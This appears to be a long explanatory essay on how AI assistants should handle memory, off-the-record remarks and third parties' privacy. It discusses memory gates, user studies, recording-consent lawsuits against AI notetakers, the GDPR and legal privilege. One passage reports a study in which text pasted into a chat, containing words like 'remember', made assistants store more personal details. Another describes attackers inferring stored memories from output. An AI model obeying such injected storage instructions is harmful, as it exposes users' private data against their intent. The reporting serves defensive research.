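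Third parties have a different problem, because they cannot see the setting. Claude marks an incognito chat with a black border, and Gemini shows an icon at the top of the screen, but Jonas can't see either one from the other end of a call. He has to trust that Maya chose the right mode and won't save the chat later. A meeting recorder on the same call would have its own settings. Google asks users to get permission before recording people in Gemini's voice mode, so it is up to Maya to protect Jonas.

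Some users want an assistant to use its memory in a conversation but not bring up that conversation later. Maya, for example, may want the assistant to use everything it knows about her team to plan cover for Jonas, and then never mention his departure elsewhere. A personalised temporary chat works if she finishes the plan in one afternoon. If she needs to continue the next day, she must either save the chat, which exposes it to regular memory, or start over.

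A locked chat would let her return to the plan, but it is more a separate compartment than a no-memory mode. It can read regular memory while keeping new messages out of regular chats. Android Authority found text in the app before release indicating that messages in one locked chat can personalise other locked chats. Users can also tell ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" about something it remembers, but OpenAI promises only that this reduces future references.

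None of these controls lets Maya tell the assistant to discuss Jonas's plans with her alone and stay quiet when Priya asks.

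## Deciding what to write into memory

A no-memory mode covers a whole conversation, but Maya would want the assistant to remember the rest of the ordinary work call in which Jonas made his remark. To exclude only that remark, the assistant needs a memory gate, a filter applied before the system saves anything to memory.

### Commands and inferences

An assistant saves a detail either when the user tells it to, as in "remember that I'm vegetarian", or when it infers that the detail will be useful later. The company decides what its system treats as useful, and users influence those inferences only through what they mention.

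Zaman and Hoque's audit showed that most stored memories are inferences, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found the same pattern in 2,050 ChatGPT memories. It classified 28% of them as containing personal data under EU law and 52% as recording something about the user's state of mind, most often a desire. The 28% is approximate because a language model classified the memories, and its personal-data labels matched those of human annotators only 73% of the time.

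Wrong inferences can be hard to correct. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that when agents in simulated support conversations brought up stored details, users confirmed them or didn't object, which entrenched the incorrect ones. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted direct control over what enters memory, but struggled most with information the system had inferred.

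A command about memory may not come from the user. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with invented users, some of whom pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember". The pasted text increased storage of personal details by 25% in Microsoft's Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini. An assistant should therefore check that an instruction to store something came from the user before obeying it. It can be less strict about an instruction to leave something out, since obeying that by mistake usually does less harm.

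Many gates don't check for confidentiality. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the model to store durable information about an ongoing project, recurring goal, preference or constraint. Jonas's possible resignation would probably qualify, because it affects Maya's projects. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) describes writing to memory as a choice under uncertainty about future tasks, where storing too little weakens continuity and storing too much adds noise and privacy risk.

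### A procedure for the write decision

An assistant could decide what to do with a remark in five steps:

1. Notice any sign that the speaker does not expect a record.
2. Settle whether the speaker means "do not keep it", "do not repeat it" or "do not name me", and ask if this is unclear.
3. Settle which remarks the request covers, including earlier ones.
4. Store nothing, store the remark with a restriction, or store only a harmless remainder.
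5. Tell the people concerned what the assistant did.

Jonas gives the clearest possible sign by saying "off the record", but other speakers only talk less carefully than usual. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, surveyed people who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten, and some had been distressed, drunk or short of sleep at the time. The setting is also evidence, since people expect more discretion on a one-on-one call than in a team meeting. An explicit phrase should bind the assistant, and weaker signs are a reason to keep the remark out of memory until the assistant can ask.

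Jonas is the best person to ask what he meant, and he is still on the call. But it would be unkind to interrupt with a question about data storage when someone has just disclosed depression. The assistant could wait until the end and ask, without naming the subject, "Should I keep any of that last part for Maya, or none of it?" If nobody answers, the assistant should assume the strictest meaning. Xu and colleagues argue that a user can usually add back something a gate wrongly withheld, while unwanted storage is harder to undo.

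Journalists honour an off-the-record request only if they agreed to it before the source spoke, which protects them from losing a story they have already heard. An assistant has no story to lose, so it has little reason to hold Jonas to that rule. Some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed realised only afterwards that the chatbot had retained what they said. Product design can make late requests harder to honour. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended and now saves during the chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this change removes a pause in which users might have decided not to keep the exchange. Engineers could restore the pause by holding possible memories in a buffer until the conversation ends, though a new deadline would then reach the user's other conversations a little later. If the system has already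 saved the remark, the assistant can honour the request only by deleting it.

A late request should also cover earlier sentences that reveal the secret, such as a question about sick pay that Jonas asked ten minutes before. It should not automatically cover commitments. If Jonas promised a report by Friday and then declared the whole call off the record, Maya may already be relying on the promise, so the assistant should ask both of them before leaving it out of memory.

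### Nothing, a restriction or a remainder

If Jonas meant "do not keep it", the assistant should not store anything about the remark, including inferences from it. Maya will still remember it herself.

If he meant "do not repeat it", the assistant may store what Maya needs with a restriction attached. She needs to know that he may leave, but probably not why, so the depression can stay out in either case. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a Microsoft system in which a language model labels each memory private or public before storing it. At retrieval, user u can reach memory m only if this condition is true:

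V(u, m) = (m is public) ∨ (m is private ∧ u owns m)

If Maya owns the memory, Priya's question cannot retrieve it, however closely the words match. The database applies this condition as a filter, so nobody can bypass it by persuading the model. The protection depends on the label, because a private memory wrongly labelled public would be open to everyone. On a synthetic benchmark of 672 interactions, the system labelled 96.0% of memories correctly. The labelling prompt treats health data as private and organisational announcements as public. A possible resignation fits neither category, so the model might mislabel it.

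Written rules can make what enters memory more predictable. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a memory in which the model proposes statements, each with a supporting quotation, and rules decide which to admit. In their example, a student mentions a preferred language and an exam grade in one chat message. The rules admit the language but reject the grade, because they don't accept a chat as evidence of a grade. A similar rule could reject any statement whose supporting quotation comes from an off-the-record passage. People can read and test such a rule, but it works only if the model has noticed that the passage was off the record. The paper reports one demonstration run and no measurements. The design also keeps the original message, including the grade, until someone asks the system to forget it, so it could honour a request not to repeat something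 but not a request not to keep it.

If Jonas meant "do not name me", removing his name will not be enough to hide his identity in a small team. The assistant could store only Maya's plan, such as "Maya wants a second person trained on every project by the end of the quarter". This helps her plan without pointing to anyone. But she must actually have decided on it, otherwise the assistant would be storing a false statement. The plan also has to cover every project, since a plan for Jonas's project alone would draw attention to him.

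Finally, the assistant should tell Jonas and Maya what it did. "I haven't saved the last part of this call to memory" is enough. It should not claim that no copy exists, because the provider or a meeting recorder may have one. A notice that names the topic can also reveal it to others if it appears while Maya is sharing her screen. Xu and colleagues recommend that confirmation come from the system's own records, since a model's account of what it did may be wrong. The list of memories that users can see is also weak confirmation. Jarin and colleagues found that it showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

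### Notes that reveal what they protect

If the assistant tries to protect Jonas by storing the instruction "never mention Jonas's health", anyone who reads it learns that there is something about his health to hide. Some storage rules would allow this instruction. *HEAMS* (2026) tests one that blocks explicitly confidential records but exempts "mere references to secrets", which arguably covers this instruction.

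The table compares what Priya could learn from four possible notes.

| Note | What Priya could learn |
|---|---|
| "Never mention Jonas's health" | Jonas probably has a health problem |
| "Don't discuss Jonas with Priya" | Maya is keeping something about Jonas from her |
| "Ask Maya before saying who might leave", saved just after the call | Somebody may be leaving, probably Jonas |
| "Refer questions about anyone's plans to leave to their manager", set for every team in advance | Nothing about Jonas |

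A note is safe if the assistant would have been equally likely to store it had there been no secret. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a secret after reading the note = odds before × P(note | secret) / P(note | no secret)

Suppose one employee in ten has a health secret, and the assistant writes "never mention this person's health" for 90% of those employees and 1% of the others. When a reader sees this note, the odds that the employee has a secret rise from 1:9 to 10:1, so the reader can be about 91% sure. The standing rule in the last row exists whether or not anyone has a secret, so the fraction is 1 and the reader learns nothing about who has one.

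A note can also affect what the model writes even when nobody else can read the note. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and had them write stories. The word never appeared, but a second model asked to match it to one of two stories chose correctly up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When told to avoid every associated theme, most models wrote so differently that the second model picked the wrong story far more often than chance. A reader could exploit that pattern too.

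Short jokes did not leak the word, and essays with a fixed structure mostly did not. A one-line answer to Priya is therefore probably safer than a long staffing report written with the note in the assistant's context. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect with user memories. An attacker could detect some of them better than chance from text that never mentioned them. When the assistant answers Priya, it can safely load the standing rule, but it should not load any note about Jonas.

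### What users want kept out, and the FENCE gate

Xu and colleagues based their gate on users' experiences. They recruited 146 adults in the United States who had used a chatbot for at least a month and had wanted it to forget something. Each participant described one to three such incidents without repeating the sensitive details, for a total of 179.

Three researchers independently coded the same 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them coded the rest and added a category for stigmatised activities. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, even when the team recruited another 50 people to check. The table lists the 15 categories with some examples.

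| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Names, addresses, account details |
| Health | Diagnoses, medication, therapy |
| Finances | Debt, income, benefits |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, immigration, formal investigations |
| Professional identity and career | Job searches, performance issues, workplace conflict |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Pregnancy, fertility, sexual activity |
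| Romantic relationships | Breakups, cheating, doubts about a partner |
| Family and close relations | Private facts about children, parents or close friends |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflict with coworkers, neighbours or roommates |
| Emotional vulnerability | Loneliness, shame, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Adverse events and trauma | Abuse, bereavement, eviction |
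| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, addiction, rule-breaking |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, migration, racialised experiences |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, party preference, activism |

Two researchers independently coded the incidents using the final list and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. This is strong agreement, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the coders had helped create the categories, and people who hadn't might agree less. Xu and colleagues report no frequencies because they recruited only people who already had something they wanted forgotten.

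The list would cover both parts of what Jonas confided, under health and career, and the complaint against Maya would count as an administrative proceeding. However, the survey covered only information that users had disclosed themselves, and not what people in Jonas's position wanted someone else's assistant to forget.

The gate, called FENCE, applies the categories as standing rules. During setup, the user chooses which categories to protect, and all 15 are on by default. A small local language model then checks each message. If it detects a protected category, FENCE excludes the entire conversation from memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user sets a longer period. A banner lists the detected categories. The user can keep the conversation in the history but out of memory, or return it to normal treatment.

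The team tested four models on 1,300 messages, comparing their labels with the majority view of three researchers. The local model used in FENCE found 82% of the category labels, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. The best cloud model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, and 66% of the labels it applied were correct. A missed label doesn't always expose a conversation, because a message about a breakup may also trigger the category for emotional vulnerability. False alarms can remove useful context because FENCE acts on whole conversations. It would discard the project planning from Maya's call along with what was said in confidence. One participant objected that a long chat can hold years of unrelated context, and another suggested removing only the sensitive details.

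Fifteen people then compared FENCE with a version that let them manage memories only after the system had stored them. Each person tried both versions, in varying order, using a fictional scenario based on an incident of their own.

| Measure | Median without FENCE | Median with FENCE | Participants who rated FENCE higher / the same / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what memory does (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
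| Usability (1–7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Mental effort (1–9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 |

The first three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the difference in effort was not. Without FENCE, only three people found the memory controls on their own, and seven just asked the chatbot to forget.

A sample of 15 people can reveal a large and consistent preference when each participant serves as their own comparison, but it can't show how common that preference is. The three who found the controls are 20% of the sample, but by a standard calculation the share among similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The sessions lasted only an hour, and all the participants had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something.

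Xu and colleagues infer from the ratings that protection did not make the assistant noticeably less useful. The evidence is weak because none of the compared tasks included a later conversation in which a missing memory would have mattered.

### The cost of leaving things out

Failing to store a fact can cause harm. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy in March may ask for a dinner recipe in June. The assistant could compare this risk with the risk of storing the fact by asking whether p × B is greater than q × H. Here p is the chance that a later conversation will need the fact, B is the harm that having it would prevent, q is the chance that it reaches the wrong person, and H is the harm this would cause. For a user's own allergy, p × B will usually be greater, which favours storing it. For Jonas's depression, Maya would get most of the benefit and Jonas would bear the harm,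 so even if p × B were greater, her assistant would not be entitled to ignore the condition he set.

The assistant can often store a practical consequence of a diagnosis instead of the diagnosis itself. For cooking, "Suggest recipes without gluten" is enough and reveals less than "has coeliac disease". Xu and colleagues also suggest letting users make exceptions, since someone may want the assistant to forget health information in general but remember an allergy. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a coarser setting. It gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude can remember once the user allows sensitive topics, but the same switch also allows topics such as religion and politics. Users can delete individual entries afterwards.

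Signs of suicide risk are harder to handle, because an ordinary question can mean something different after an earlier conversation about self-harm. When OpenAI tested summaries that carry this context forward, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a false record that someone is suicidal could be harmful. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) also warns that memory can sustain delusions from one conversation to the next and still fail to reveal a growing risk.

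OpenAI keeps this safety use separate from the memory that personalises answers. This lets a company exclude health from ordinary memory and still keep some warning signs, provided it tells users about the exception. The exception should be narrow enough to leave out Jonas's remark that he was in treatment, which is not in itself a sign of danger.

### Three possible defaults

An assistant that stores everything useful unless told otherwise gives users the most continuity. This is essentially OpenAI's approach, and it suits people with long-running projects. One participant in the FENCE study let the assistant remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% with the 2026 system.

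The drawback is that sensitive details enter memory too, and training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI promised in 2024 to steer ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health unprompted, and a help page for its year-in-review feature says the model is trained not to. Yet *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found health information in the memories of 35% of the users it examined, and OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

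Asking each time would suit users who want to approve every memory, but it would be tiring. In the data behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, ChatGPT saved about two memories in each conversation where it saved any, and users had requested almost none of them. People asked that often tend to click yes without reading. On a call, the assistant would also normally ask Maya, although the secret is Jonas's.

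Never storing certain categories of information protects people who don't think about memory. Anthropic has applied a version of this default since August 2026. It never lets Claude save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even for users who allow sensitive topics. Xu and colleagues also favour exclusion by category, but want users to choose the categories. They point out that Anthropic's public list does not explicitly cover several kinds of information that people in their survey wanted forgotten, including emotional vulnerability, conflicts with other people and career troubles.

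For an assistant that joins calls, excluding information by category is the safest starting point, because people like Jonas cannot change Maya's settings. The assistant can still save ordinary project details without asking. It would then need to ask only when someone seems to want discretion but has not made clear what kind. This should happen rarely enough that people will read the question.

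## Speech by and about people who did not agree to be remembered

Jonas has no account with the company that makes Maya's assistant, has not accepted its terms, and cannot see what the assistant has stored about him. What he has agreed to depends on how the assistant received his words.

In the simplest case, Maya finishes a call with Jonas that the assistant did not join, then types that he is ill and may resign. Jonas agreed that Maya could know this, but he probably didn't think about her telling an assistant. But Maya can hardly describe her work without mentioning the people she works with. Wiretap laws don't restrict her either, because they cover capturing a conversation, not retelling it. The assistant gets her version of what Jonas said, including any mistakes, so it should store that version as her account.

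On the call in the Maya case, the assistant heard Jonas directly. If he saw its name in the list of participants and carried on, he arguably accepted a transcript, but not everything a company can do with one. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound AI, whose voice agent answers restaurants' phones. The plaintiff heard a notice that her call to a Chipotle would be recorded, but she argues that nobody told her a separate AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. Jonas could similarly complain that nobody told him Priya would be able to query the assistant's memory of the call.

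People near a wearable recorder may have agreed to even less. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), from the law firm Clifford Chance, warns organisations about smart glasses and notetaking devices shaped like tie clips or credit cards. Someone who doesn't know about such a device cannot accept being recorded by continuing to talk.

People may also keep talking because they think the assistant has stopped recording. They may all have agreed to be recorded, but only during a meeting they now believe is over. A conversation of this kind led to a lawsuit in August 2026.

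### Waninger v. Marathon Engineering

Lindsay Waninger worked as an environmental scientist for Marathon Engineering, a New Jersey company. She alleges that three company representatives fired her on a video call in February 2025, less than three months after she started. An administrator had switched on Fireflies.ai, an AI notetaker, which kept transcribing after she left the call. The managers then discussed their ideal replacement, and one of them added, "hopefully a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies emailed her a link to the full transcript. She is suing for gender discrimination, and The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker* (2026) stresses that no court has decided whether her account is true.

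The notetaker did what the company had configured it to do, as the law firm Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) points out. Emailing the transcript to participants makes sense when everyone stays to the end. To handle other meetings, an assistant could start a new segment of the transcript whenever somebody joins or leaves. If P(s) is the set of people present during segment s, participant i would by default receive only these segments:

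T(i) = {s : i ∈ P(s)}

Waninger would have received the segment in which the managers fired her, and only the managers would have received the rest. The rule also works for people who join late. Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* remind staff that a summary may include what people said before someone joined. The assistant would also need the attendance list later, to decide who may be present when it uses a memory.

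Splitting the transcript settles who receives each part, but perhaps the assistant should not have transcribed the second segment at all. FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* (2026), another law firm's advice to employers, recommends appointing someone to confirm that recording has stopped before anyone continues talking. An assistant could do this itself. The meeting had served its purpose once Waninger left, so the assistant could have stopped transcribing and asked the others whether to continue.

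In a meeting of thirty people, participants come and go so often that pausing each time would be disruptive. The assistant could instead start new segments silently and pause only when the host, its own user or the person under discussion leaves. It would still sometimes mistake a lost connection for a departure, or count two people sharing a laptop as one.

A pause would also have left Waninger without the transcript. Parker Poe accepts that she would not have sued if the notetaker hadn't sent it, but puts more weight on the remark itself. If a manager did say it, the notetaker gave her evidence that dismissed employees rarely get. It is unclear whether a court would admit an AI-generated account, and FordHarrison wants a hearing on its reliability first. FordHarrison adds that even an inadmissible transcript would probably have to be disclosed to the other side and could lead to witnesses.

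Losing such evidence is a real drawback of stopping. The rule is still defensible if the assistant applies it to every meeting, because then it is not choosing what to hide. An assistant that kept listening in case somebody said something unlawful would record many innocent conversations, and the employer would usually hold the recordings. Once a transcript exists, however, the assistant should not delete it to protect the managers. Harvard tells staff under a litigation hold (an instruction to preserve material for a lawsuit) to keep transcripts of meetings they hosted.

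### One-party and all-party consent

US federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one party consents, while California requires the consent of every party, as MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains. Maya's consent would be enough to record Jonas if only the federal rule applied, but she would probably need his as well if he were working from California. An assistant often can't tell where everyone is, so it is safer to ask everyone for consent.

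One-party consent works only while someone who consented is part of the conversation. At Marathon, the company's own people stayed on the call, so the recording may well have been lawful. But if Maya leaves a call, her assistant stays, and nobody still talking has agreed to the recording, even the more permissive rule no longer covers it. The assistant should therefore leave when its user does, unless the others ask it to stay.

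Under the federal rule, one party's consent is not enough if the recording serves a criminal or tortious purpose. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy.) Plaintiffs suing the makers of notetakers rely heavily on this exception, because the customer who switched the tool on has nearly always consented.

### The Otter ruling

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* combines four class actions against Otter.ai, whose notetaker joins online meetings. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the notetaker joins automatically, records and transcribes what people say, takes screenshots, and creates voiceprints that identify speakers from one meeting to the next, all without notifying participants or getting their consent. They also allege that Otter trains its models on the recordings and leaves its customers to get everyone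 else's permission. O'Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, notes that the lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. Another participant's notetaker recorded him, so his position is much like Jonas's.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for Northern California granted in part Otter's request to dismiss the case. The table is based on O'Connell's account and the summary in MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

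| Claim | Result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretapping | Proceeds | Otter plausibly had a tortious purpose, so its customer's consent may not be enough |
| California wiretapping and eavesdropping | Core claims proceed | Otter plausibly acted as a third party |
| Illinois biometric privacy | Proceeds | The alleged capture of voiceprints |
| Federal and state computer access | Dismissed | The plaintiffs had not shown a loss that these laws recognise |
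| Invasion of privacy | Proceeds for one plaintiff | That plaintiff described a call with a medical provider, while others only called their calls "sensitive" |

The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims. The result in the last row is awkward for people who want to protect a confidence, because bringing such a claim might require Jonas, for example, to state in a court filing that he had been talking about his health.

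Otter's main defence was that it merely acts for the customer who invites it. California's wiretapping provision exempts the parties to a conversation, and a tool that is only an extension of one party, like a tape recorder, could share that exemption. Judge Lee did not accept the defence at this stage. *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), from the law firm Baird Holm, explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models.

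In an earlier case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone, the same court applied a stricter test for providers, which Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) calls the capability test. Under this test, a provider is a third party if it can use the calls for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

A federal court in Illinois was more lenient in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* in January 2026, when a patient objected to an AI tool that analysed her calls to a dental company. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, reports that the court considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the phone service, so the tool fell under an exception for the ordinary course of business. The court left the patient free to try again, and the case is continuing, according to the National Law Review.

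Judge Lee ruled only on the pleadings, so she assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decided whether they would support a legal claim. She made no finding about what Otter actually did. Some summaries blur this distinction. Clifford Chance writes that the court held that Otter "was a third-party eavesdropper", and O'Connell uses the phrase "liable eavesdropper", though he also says the order is not a verdict. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, describes the case more exactly, as one "still in its infancy" in which the judge has made it possible to treat Otter as an eavesdropper.

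Even so, the ruling gives designers a good reason not to train models on the speech of people who aren't users. If a provider uses Jonas's words only to help Maya, it can argue more strongly that it is her tool, and Jonas has less to object to.

### Granola, Fireflies and Google

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same court in July 2026, concerns a notetaker that other participants cannot see because it captures sound from the user's computer instead of sending a bot into the meeting. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify them, but both are off by default. In *The Wave Continues to Build*, Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) call it novel that the plaintiff never used Granola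 or agreed to its terms, although Brewer had not used Otter or agreed to its terms either.

Barnes & Thornburg doubted that the federal claim would survive, because the regional appeals court requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. A day later, Judge Lee accepted that Otter could plausibly have had such a purpose, which probably helps the case against Granola. When Bleicher and Landis reviewed the litigation on 22 October 2026, they described the complaint against Granola but no ruling.

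Fireflies faces suits under Illinois biometric law, including *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, over voiceprints of speakers who allegedly never consented. Another suit is pending in California. According to Barnes & Thornburg, no court had ruled on the merits of any case against the three companies as of August 2026.

Google has done better so far. In *Thele v. Google*, users objected that Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. Bleicher and Landis report that a judge dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. She also found that they could not seek an injunction, since they could turn the features off themselves. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Jonas could answer the point about the injunction, because he cannot turn off anything in Maya's account.

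### What European law adds

US recording law mainly covers the moment of capture, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies for as long as somebody keeps the data. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For Maya's work assistant, this would usually be her employer. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026) lists three of those duties: having a lawful basis, giving notice, and keeping data to a minimum.

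These duties protect Jonas even when Maya only types what he told her. A controller that gets someone's data from another person must normally inform the subject within a month. Health data has extra protection, so the company would need Jonas's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to store a record of his depression. He could also ask for a copy of the data the assistant holds about him and, in many circumstances, ask the company to delete it.

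The GDPR does not cover what an individual does as part of a "purely personal or household activity". If Jonas were Maya's brother and she asked her own assistant how to support him, the exemption would probably cover her. The company behind the assistant would still have to comply, because the exemption does not extend to those who provide the tools for household use. As Jonas's manager, Maya could not rely on the exemption, because her purpose is professional.

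The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier directive with a similar exemption, concerned a church volunteer in Sweden who had described her colleagues on a web page, including one who had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that publishing this to an unlimited audience was not a household activity, and that the injury counted as health data.

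In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man's home security camera also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held that this was not purely personal either. Someone who wears a recorder in a café would struggle to distinguish their case from his. But a recording can still be lawful without the exemption for purely personal activity. Ryneš had put up the camera after attacks on his home, and the footage helped identify two suspects. The court accepted that his interest in protecting his family and property could count in his favour. A dismissed employee could make a similar argument for keeping a transcript.

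### Working norms

An assistant should announce itself before it starts listening, and again when somebody new arrives. Harvard's staff may start recording only once everyone has consented, and must normally leave the assistant off if anyone objects. Thomas and Pregasen would also tell people why the recording is being made, how long it will be kept, and how to refuse or leave. An assistant with persistent memory has to mention the memory too, as in "I'm transcribing this call for Maya, and I may remember parts of it in later conversations". Parker Poe observes that most people barely react to these notices, and Jonas may not feel free to object to his own manager's assistant, so his silence is only weak evidence that he agrees.

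A participant needs a way to change his mind about being recorded without having to argue. MoFo reports that some notetakers let only the host or subscriber control them, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription, and it suggests that providers consider letting everyone do so. However, pressing pause shows everyone that something sensitive is coming. The assistant can soften this by not showing who pressed it. It should also tell everyone before it resumes, or another participant could quietly undo the pause.

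A paused assistant has to stop listening as well as saving. California law covers learning the contents of a conversation without consent, so by O'Connell's reading, a notetaker that transcribes speech but never stores the audio is still exposed to liability. A full pause would also cut off the live captions that a deaf colleague depends on. Harvard's suggested wording for switching an assistant off includes a question about accessibility needs, and the group could then agree to captions that nobody stores.

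The assistant should stop recording once the meeting has served its purpose, even if people are still talking. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) comments that current tools don't detect when a sensitive conversation is "socially 'over'". An assistant can use goodbyes and the departure of a key person as signs that the meeting has ended. A wearable device isn't tied to a meeting, so its user should turn it on for a particular conversation instead of leaving it on all day. Some conversations should not be recorded at all. Harvard, for example, asks staff to disable assistants when discussing employee performance or privileged legal advice. Lawyers have further duties when the advice is privileged.

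The assistant should not build profiles of third parties. If it recognises Jonas's voice on every call Maya makes, it can gather a file on him that neither of them asked for. It can usually label speakers using the names in the meeting software instead. Some meeting tools also measure how long and how fast each person speaks and analyse their sentiment, which employers can turn into engagement scores. A record that Jonas's voice has sounded flat since March could reveal almost as much as his own words. Thomas and Pregasen advise disabling these analysis features unless there is a documented need and people have received notice.

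Finally, the assistant should keep what Maya needs to know about Jonas separate from the rest of its memory. Each entry could record whom it concerns, whether Maya reported it or the assistant heard it, and what she needs it for. The system could then exclude these entries from training, delete them when Maya no longer needs them, and find them if Jonas asks for a copy. But the labels could create a profile of Jonas, since anyone who can search by name can pull up everything about him. The assistant should therefore search by name only to answer Jonas's requests or delete entries, and should retrieve entries for Maya only by task, such as planning cover for a project.

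### The comparison with a notebook

Maya could write "Jonas is depressed and may resign" in a paper notebook without announcing it, letting Jonas pause her note-taking, or deleting the page when the project ends. An assistant that follows all these norms would be less useful to her than that notebook, and she might reasonably ask why she should pay for it.

When Maya types up her own recollection, the assistant is comparable to a paper notebook and should let her record things almost as freely. If Jonas asked her not to keep a record, his request covers both the notebook and the assistant. Otherwise, she can keep a short private note of what he told her, subject to the limits on who else may see it.

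The comparison to a notebook is much weaker when the assistant hears Jonas directly. A notebook holds what Maya noticed and thought worth writing down. It cannot stay in a meeting after she leaves, recognise his voice or answer Priya's questions, and its manufacturer does not receive a copy. Most of the norms address these differences. The drawback for Maya is that she can't look up exactly what Jonas said three months ago, but Jonas probably spoke freely because he assumed nobody could.

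Some people can't take notes as well as others. Romero (2026), in *She recorded meetings for her ADHD*, reports on a former Dow Jones employee who recorded meetings because of her ADHD. Her manager had approved the recordings, but by her account, the company then cited them when it fired her. Harvard handles such cases separately, through staff who arrange disability accommodations. An assistant could likewise allow one participant a fuller transcript for personal use and keep it out of any memory that others can query. The other participants should still know that the transcript exists, but they don't need to know why.

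## Handling privileged and court-protected material

To help Maya prepare for her talk with the company's lawyer, the assistant needs her account of what happened, including the parts that look bad. If the complaint becomes a lawsuit, the other side may ask for her conversation with the assistant. Only a legal protection can keep that conversation from a judge, and US courts spent much of 2026 deciding whether any such protection covers what people type into an AI.

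### Privilege, work product and waiver

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gives the three usual conditions for attorney-client privilege. The communication must be between a client and their attorney, the client must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. If Maya shouted at someone in a meeting, she could not refuse to answer questions about the shouting just because she had told a lawyer about it.

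In federal civil cases, the work-product rule protects documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The protection is weaker than privilege for factual material, which the other side can sometimes get by showing a substantial need.

The two protections also differ in how people lose them. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, explains that sharing a privileged communication with any outsider generally waives the privilege, while work product loses its protection only if it goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. This is because privilege protects a private relationship, which any outsider can intrude on, while work-product protection keeps one side's thinking from the other side, which showing notes to a friend does not threaten.

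| | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Confidential communications for legal advice | Material prepared because of litigation |
| Whether a lawyer must be involved | Yes | Courts disagree |
| What usually waives it | Sharing it with any outsider | Sharing it with an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one |

### Which relationships deserve a privilege

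Every privilege withholds evidence from a court, so judges create new ones reluctantly. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, proposed four conditions for recognising one:

1. The people speak in the belief that nobody will disclose what they say.
2. The relationship cannot work properly without that confidentiality.
3. The community wants to foster the relationship.
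4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

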